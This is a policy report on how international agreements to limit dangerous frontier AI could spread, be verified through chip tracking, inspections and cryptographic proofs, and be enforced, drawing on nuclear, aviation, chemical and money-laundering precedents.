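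Common standards can spread without pressure. If the Paris signatories agreed on one good test of models' biological abilities, a developer in India or Brazil might use it because designing another would be expensive and customers already trusted the first. A government could also adopt the test without joining an agreement, which might suit the US government. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, defended this flexibility after the Paris meeting, stressing that states could monitor models in different ways.

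In 2023, the G7 issued an 11-point voluntary code for companies as part of its Hiroshima process, and it has since tried to spread the code as a standard. About fifty countries have supported the process as "friends", and the OECD publishes companies' answers to the same questions about how they follow the code. But it has been easier to gain support for the process than to extend its obligations. TV BUS's *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!*, an opinion article from 2026, argues that the process lost momentum and that by 2025 the G7 valued safety mainly as a way to reassure customers. The OECD's questions make companies easier to compare, but a company can answer all of them honestly and still have weak safeguards.

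Both the Call and the Paris Declaration allow other countries to join later. Britain, France and Japan did not sign the Call in September but signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, as did Sierra Leone. So far, 24 countries have signed at least one of the texts, but only five (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) have signed both. Joining is easy now because it requires so little. If members added a threshold, some might leave and others might hesitate, so a long list of signatories now does not guarantee a broad agreement later.

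A group can bring its text to the UN. The General Assembly could endorse the idea of an institution by majority vote, and António Guterres has already welcomed the idea. DCNews reports that Stubb would like an institution within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that he told *Politico* he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject it only because of the UN connection.

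The rules against money laundering spread in all four ways. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, with sixteen members. The next year it issued forty recommendations rather than a treaty. Its members reviewed one another's laws, and in 2000 they published a list of fifteen uncooperative countries and territories. Banks became warier of customers from those places, which gave governments there a strong reason to change their laws. All fifteen were off the list by 2006. The Security Council urged every state in 2005 to apply the recommendations, and China joined the task force in 2007. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the recommendations.

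Despite this success, criminals still launder enormous sums, so governments can adopt a rule almost everywhere without solving the problem. The founders also controlled the financial system that everyone else needed. The Paris signatories account for many of AI's customers but, without the United States and China, few of its frontier developers. They might persuade a company that sells access to its model, but they have no penalty comparable to closing a bank account for one that publishes its weights.

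The Budapest Convention on cybercrime shows how an agreement can gain many members without including the countries that matter most. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, drafted it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in 2001. About eighty countries have joined, but China and Russia have not. Russia objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored abroad without asking the other government, and both countries preferred a treaty that every state could help to write. Russia took its own proposal to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. Governments now have two overlapping treaties, and investigators still find it hard to get help from some of the countries where the worst offenders live.

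The AI pledges could go the same way, because China did not help write either of them and has its own project. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would emphasise development and access and probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The same month, the BRICS countries called for AI governance centred on the UN. A developing country might then choose the Chinese organisation for technology and the Paris group for safety. This would do no harm if both used the same tests, but if the tests differed, a company could choose the easier one and claim to meet international standards.

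The two sides are most likely to meet at the G20. Støre hopes that both the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 in 2027 will take up the Call, because these groups are more focused than the UN. Britain signed the Paris text but not the Call, and is promoting its own Manchester Compact. Eight of the G20's nineteen member countries have signed the Paris text, the Call or both. The other eleven include the United States, China, India and Russia, and any of them could block a joint declaration because the G20 works by consensus. Britain's AI Security Institute could help by offering a way to test models rather than another statement of principles. The United States has tested models with the institute before, and China could try the method on its own models without handing over any results.

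## Verifying an agreement and proposals for an international AI body

The pledges so far leave each government and company to report on itself. That may satisfy allies, but a state that doubts its rival's restraint has a reason to race too, so rivals would want a way to check each other's compliance. In the case of the model that helps with a pathogen, the other two governments might want to know whether the company had trained such a model, what it could do, whether its safeguards worked, whether its weights could be stolen, and whether the company had reported misuse honestly.

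| What inspectors would check | Evidence they would need | What a state would fear revealing | How mature the method is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Chip counts, power and network records, logs of what the chips computed | Military computing and the design of its best models | Inspectors could visit known sites now; automatic records need years of development |
| A model's capabilities | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | The weights, and its own secret test questions | Tests exist, but rivals cannot yet run them confidentially on the largest models |
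| Safeguards on a deployed model | A list of running copies, records of blocked requests, trial attacks | Users' conversations, and weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Outsiders can probe public services now; nobody can monitor every copy |
| Security of the weights | Access to buildings, networks and staff records; trial break-ins | A map of its own defences | Ordinary security audits exist; none can prove that no copy has leaked |
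| An incident report | Account records, logs, interviews, the victim's version | Embarrassing failures and intelligence sources | Voluntary reporting works now; finding unreported incidents is hard |

The main political obstacle to verification is states' fear of exposing sensitive information. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off in which the openness that proves a state's compliance may also make it less secure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of them work, notes that a verification scheme suited to road traffic figures may be useless for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

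### Training runs

Training is the easiest of the five to check because it needs so much equipment. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5×10^26 arithmetic operations, on chips that each deliver 4×10^14 useful operations a second. One chip would need 1.25×10^12 seconds, or about 40,000 years. To finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the developer would need about 145,000 chips.

That speed is realistic for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 of these chips draw about 10 megawatts, so the whole run would draw about 145 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Even a 10,000-chip site needs visibly more cooling equipment than is normal for a building of its size. One program for reading satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap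 and Barten think a government that tried hard might hide 10,000 chips, but that hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

A cheating government could train a model on fewer chips for longer, but with 10,000 chips this would take about four years, and the model would be out of date by then. It could also link fifteen sites of 10,000 chips each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models.

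The calculation is much less reassuring for a lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in four proposed agreements. Two would forbid training runs above 10^27 operations, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. At the same chip speed and training time, a run at the lowest of these limits needs a thousandth as many chips as a run at the highest, so inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

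| Limit on a training run | Chips that reach it in 100 days | Would satellites find one undisguised site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 289,000 | Almost certainly |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | Probably not |
| 10^24 operations | 290 | No |

Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 145,000 chips today would take about 9,000 in four years, and a site housing them would be near the limit of what satellites can detect. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

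Tracking chips from the factory is probably more reliable than looking for buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to registered sites. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Of about 20 million, researchers have traced nearly 16 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Those chips would be enough for almost seven runs of the size above if one government had them all.

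At a registered site, inspectors would need to know what the chips had computed. A data centre with 200,000 chips has 20 million chip-days in 100 days, and the forbidden run needs 14.5 million. If the operator can account for 90% of its chip-days, the remaining 2 million are too few for that run. To check the operator's account, inspectors could take snapshots of a model during training and rerun short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world as evidence of what the site did. This would help only at sites inspectors already knew about.

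Estimates differ on when such methods will be ready. Harack and colleagues find that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Ansari cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years to develop chips that meter their own work, and another four years to replace enough of the old ones. The estimates partly concern different equipment, since Harack and colleagues would attach monitoring devices to data centres instead of waiting for new chips.

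In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think most verification methods need years of research, though greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras. However, an agreement signed soon would have to be more intrusive than one signed in ten years, when trust might also be greater.

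People are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI. Three of them rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying, and need little new technology. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5%. But a government that intimidates its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, so the real figure could be much lower.

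### What the model does after training

Inspectors testing a rival's model must first know they have the right one, because a company could submit a weakened version and deploy another. Some chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the weights and test questions from anyone not allowed to see them. According to Ansari, this doesn't yet work across the many chips that the largest models require.

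*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a mathematical way to check which model produced an answer. The company first commits to a record of every intermediate number the model computed, in a form it cannot change later. The inspector then picks a random path through the network, from the answer back to the question, and checks that each number on it follows from the ones before. A company that had used a different model would risk exposure at every step. The method cannot show whether the answer was dangerous, or whether the model had hidden its ability during the test.

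Checking safeguards is harder because they must work for every user. If a company secretly switched off its filters for a random 1% of requests, inspectors who sent 300 test requests would have a 95% chance of getting at least one unfiltered answer. If it switched them off only for a hundred accounts at a state laboratory, inspectors could send a million requests from their own accounts and notice nothing. To detect this, they would need the company's internal records, which include other people's conversations.

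Scher and Thiergart think the best hope is to keep a model's weights inside one closely watched data centre, so that there are no unknown copies. Verification would then have to cover security, which is awkward to inspect because a visitor who learns how the weights are protected also learns how to steal them. An American company would therefore be unlikely to admit Chinese officials, or a Chinese company American ones. Both sides might accept inspectors from a third country. But even those inspectors could establish only that the defences looked strong on the day, not that the weights had never been stolen, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

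Of the verification methods, incident reporting requires the least technology. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined whether 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could be used for AI. She rates voluntary reporting, including reports of misuse, as moderately feasible because developers already publish some of this information. She is more hopeful about a public database of news, company announcements and research, modelled on one that the agency's analysts use to check what governments tell them. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It would pick up a computer intrusion that the victim disclosed, but probably not a user's private conversation with a model about a virus.

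### Why use is harder to check than training

A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need about a terabyte of memory. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes each could hold it, roughly one nine-thousandth of the number used to train it. They would draw about 16 kilowatts, which nobody would notice in an office building. Koopmanschap and Barten find that even a hundred chips fit in a shipping container without unusual cooling.

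The amount of computing is smaller still. A model of this size performs very roughly 2×10^12 operations for each fragment of a word it reads or writes. An attacker who exchanged ten million fragments with it, as much text as dozens of long books, would use 2×10^19 operations, about one 25-millionth of the computing used in the training run. Removing safeguards takes more, but Ansari notes that further training usually needs less than 1% of the original computing, which here means fewer than 1,450 chips running for 100 days.

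*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the four proposed agreements, is a draft treaty that aims to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would monitor any group of more than about sixteen H100 chips. Missing a few machines may not matter for preventing such AI, but one missed machine could be enough for someone to develop a pathogen with AI.

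Governments can therefore check training much more easily than use, although CBRN misuse happens during use. An agreement about these weapons would do best to focus on the stage between the two, when a developer decides how to release a model. The easiest fact to check is whether a company has published its weights, because publication only works if people can find the files. In the pathogen case, the other two governments could learn without satellites that the company had broken a promise not to publish, but they would need inspectors to learn beforehand that the promise applied, since only a test could show that the model had crossed the threshold.

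### Four designs for an institution

Somebody would have to employ these inspectors or compare their findings. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution in the Call for Control to the IAEA, A News reported. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes such an agency in more detail and adds an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2023, Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries, as happens in aviation. The existing network of national testing institutes, which Belfield treats as an early stage of his agency, could also develop into a looser arrangement.

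| Design | What triggers action | Who would probably pay | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with inspectors | A model or training run crosses a threshold | Member states, according to their wealth | The agency reports the state to its members or the Security Council |
| Certification of countries | A country's regulation fails an audit | Member states for the audits, companies for national licences | Other countries restrict its AI products or its supply of chips |
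| Access in return for restraint | A country wants advanced chips or models | Supplier countries, at least for poor members | Supplies stop |
| Recognition of each other's tests | A developer wants to release a model in several countries | Each government, for its own institute | The other institutes stop accepting the results |

Under the first design, governments would declare their large data centres and most capable models, and the agency would compare the declarations with what its inspectors found. If the model in the pathogen case crossed the threshold, the agency would call its members together before the release. The IAEA's experience with Iran shows what could follow a refusal. The IAEA's governing board of 35 member states reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The IAEA could not punish Iran itself. Its regular budget comes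 from compulsory contributions by member states, with the richest paying most. An AI agency funded the same way would depend heavily on the United States and China.

In aviation, by contrast, governments supervise their own airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well they do this and publishes serious concerns. Individual countries then impose penalties. After American regulators downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which an international body would certify each country's regulation and other countries could refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

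This design avoids some of the secrecy problem, because foreign auditors would examine a regulator's work without needing the weights of any model. But a competent regulator may still be too close to a national champion. American officials had approved Boeing's 737 MAX, which China grounded in March 2019, two days before the United States did. Other countries can stop trusting a certificate quickly, as China did, but by then two crashes had killed 346 people. It's also hard to imagine many governments refusing American or Chinese AI products because of a failed audit.

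Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and promises them help with it. Belfield would similarly offer advanced chips to countries whose regulation had been certified by the agency he proposes. This might appeal to a government that wants computing power and has no frontier developer to restrain. It gives little leverage over the United States, where the chip designers are, and less each year over China, which is building its own chip industry. It also would not stop anyone from downloading an open model. If the reward were supervised use of the best models instead of chips, suppliers could at least withdraw it immediately.

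Chemical safety testing offers a working precedent for AI institutes that recognise each other's tests. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow common rules, which saves companies from repeating the same tests. Inspectors from other countries check that each government supervises its laboratories properly. AI institutes could similarly accept each other's ratings without exchanging the dangerous test questions behind them. Participants at the AI for Good summit also proposed compulsory model descriptions and registries of AI systems, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Both would help an institute know what a foreign counterpart had tested.

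The network needs the fewest resources of the four to start, but it protects least against a government that wants to cheat, since each institute tests only what its own country's companies submit. Governments can also combine the designs. Belfield proposes starting with shared tests, then moving to common safeguards, and then to monitoring and trial inspections. He expects this to take years or decades, which would be too slow for a model due next spring, though the shared tests could help sooner. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want the system to centre on the UN, while the United States rejects global control. Recognition of tests is the design compatible with both positions, because it needs no central authority.

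### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics usually begin with the difference between uranium and software. The IAEA assumes that a state might be able to build a bomb from 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Producing that material takes large, specialised plants, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost once they are public.

Belfield replies that chips are the scarce material. He counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear-related goods subject to export controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. His answer works well for training but not for a finished model, because anyone with sixteen chips can run a copy. The computing needed for a dangerous model also falls as methods improve, whereas physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs.

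AI development is harder to verify than nuclear activity partly because it leaves less physical evidence. Inspectors can wipe a surface in a workshop and find traces of enriched uranium years later, and the degree of enrichment shows whether the material suits a power station or a bomb. A chip that has trained a dangerous model, however, looks the same as one that has forecast the weather. Logs, power records and interviews might together reveal a lot about how chips were used, but the operator can falsify the logs and power records.

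Another objection is that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology when the IAEA began work in 1957. This difference matters less than it seems, because the IAEA also inspects privately owned reactors. Governments accept the inspections and oblige the owners to cooperate. Belfield also points to the chemical weapons inspectors, who visit private plants. To allow inspections of private companies, however, each government needs a law that lets inspectors in, and neither the United States nor China appears to have one for foreign inspectors of AI.

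A less familiar problem is that the nuclear system largely exempts the two countries that most need inspection in AI, the United States and China. The NPT lets them and three other countries keep nuclear weapons, and in those five the IAEA inspects only civilian sites that their governments volunteer. Most of its work concerns countries without the weapon. A closer model for the United States and China is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START), which let Americans and Soviets inspect each other's missile bases. However, the two sides could count missiles and had been negotiating about them for two decades.

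During the 1980s the IAEA inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared but missed a large secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gave the agency wider access. Koopmanschap and Barten expect AI inspections to fail in the same way, because as the amount of computing shrinks, hidden computing becomes impossible to find before known sites become impossible to monitor. Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that the IAEA's inspections were still worth having and that governments improved them.

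Ansari defends a limited version of the comparison. He argues that equipment that records what chips do need not withstand every attack, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. IAEA seals work the same way. Krawec asks which of the IAEA's tools would work for AI without an equivalent agency. Her approach seems more useful for the next few years. A public database of incidents could start soon, but she rates a compulsory list of each data centre's hardware as unlikely for now, because no organisation has the authority to require it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, which would remove one large objection to creating that authority.

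### Enforcement and exit

Most research on verification does not cover what should happen after inspectors find a possible violation. A single strange reading would not justify sanctions, so an agreement would probably need smaller steps first, such as a request for an explanation and then a visit at short notice. If the state refused, other members could cut off its access to chips, cloud services or their own models. The Security Council could impose stronger measures, but not against a permanent member, which could veto them.

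Engineers have also proposed building penalties into the hardware. A chip could need a digital licence that expires regularly, and it might slow to 1% of its normal speed if the licence isn't renewed. A country that broke the agreement could then lose most of its computing power within weeks. But whoever issues the licences could also cripple another country's hospitals and banks, so Ansari expects importing countries to object. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would reduce the danger of abuse, though it would also let a friendly government protect a violator. Nobody has yet built chips with locks that could withstand tampering by a state that possesses them.

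Once a model's weights are published, no penalty can undo the release, so the agreement would need to act beforehand. For example, it could require developers to announce any test result above the threshold and wait while other governments examine the result.

A government can also leave an agreement legally. Finke proposes a fixed period of five years for limits on frontier AI. The conditions for relaxing the limits would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on these conditions within the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

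Finke recommends four months' notice for an earlier exit, which is slightly longer than the 100-day training run above. A government willing to break the agreement could start the run on the day it gave notice and have a new model before its obligations ended, so inspectors would need full access until the last day. If the government waited until its obligations ended to start the run, the other members would have more than seven months to prepare between the notice and the finished model.

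Withdrawals from earlier treaties have had different results. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. Many governments have never accepted that it left legally, but their objections did not prevent it from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States gave notice in 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the treaty ended the next year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, would end for every member if one gave notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

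Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI. That would make the commitments stronger, but it might also keep Washington and Beijing from signing, since each would be giving up its right to leave an agreement the other might break. A clause that lets members suspend only the obligation affected by a breach could be easier to accept, because inspections and incident reports would continue during the dispute.

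The agreement should also specify what a departing member keeps. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to take back equipment if a buyer left the NPT. Chip exporters could write the same right into their contracts, although recovering 100,000 chips from an unwilling government would be difficult. Access to a closed model could end the day a member left. A departing member would keep any weights or test questions it had received, so members should be more hesitant to share those than results.
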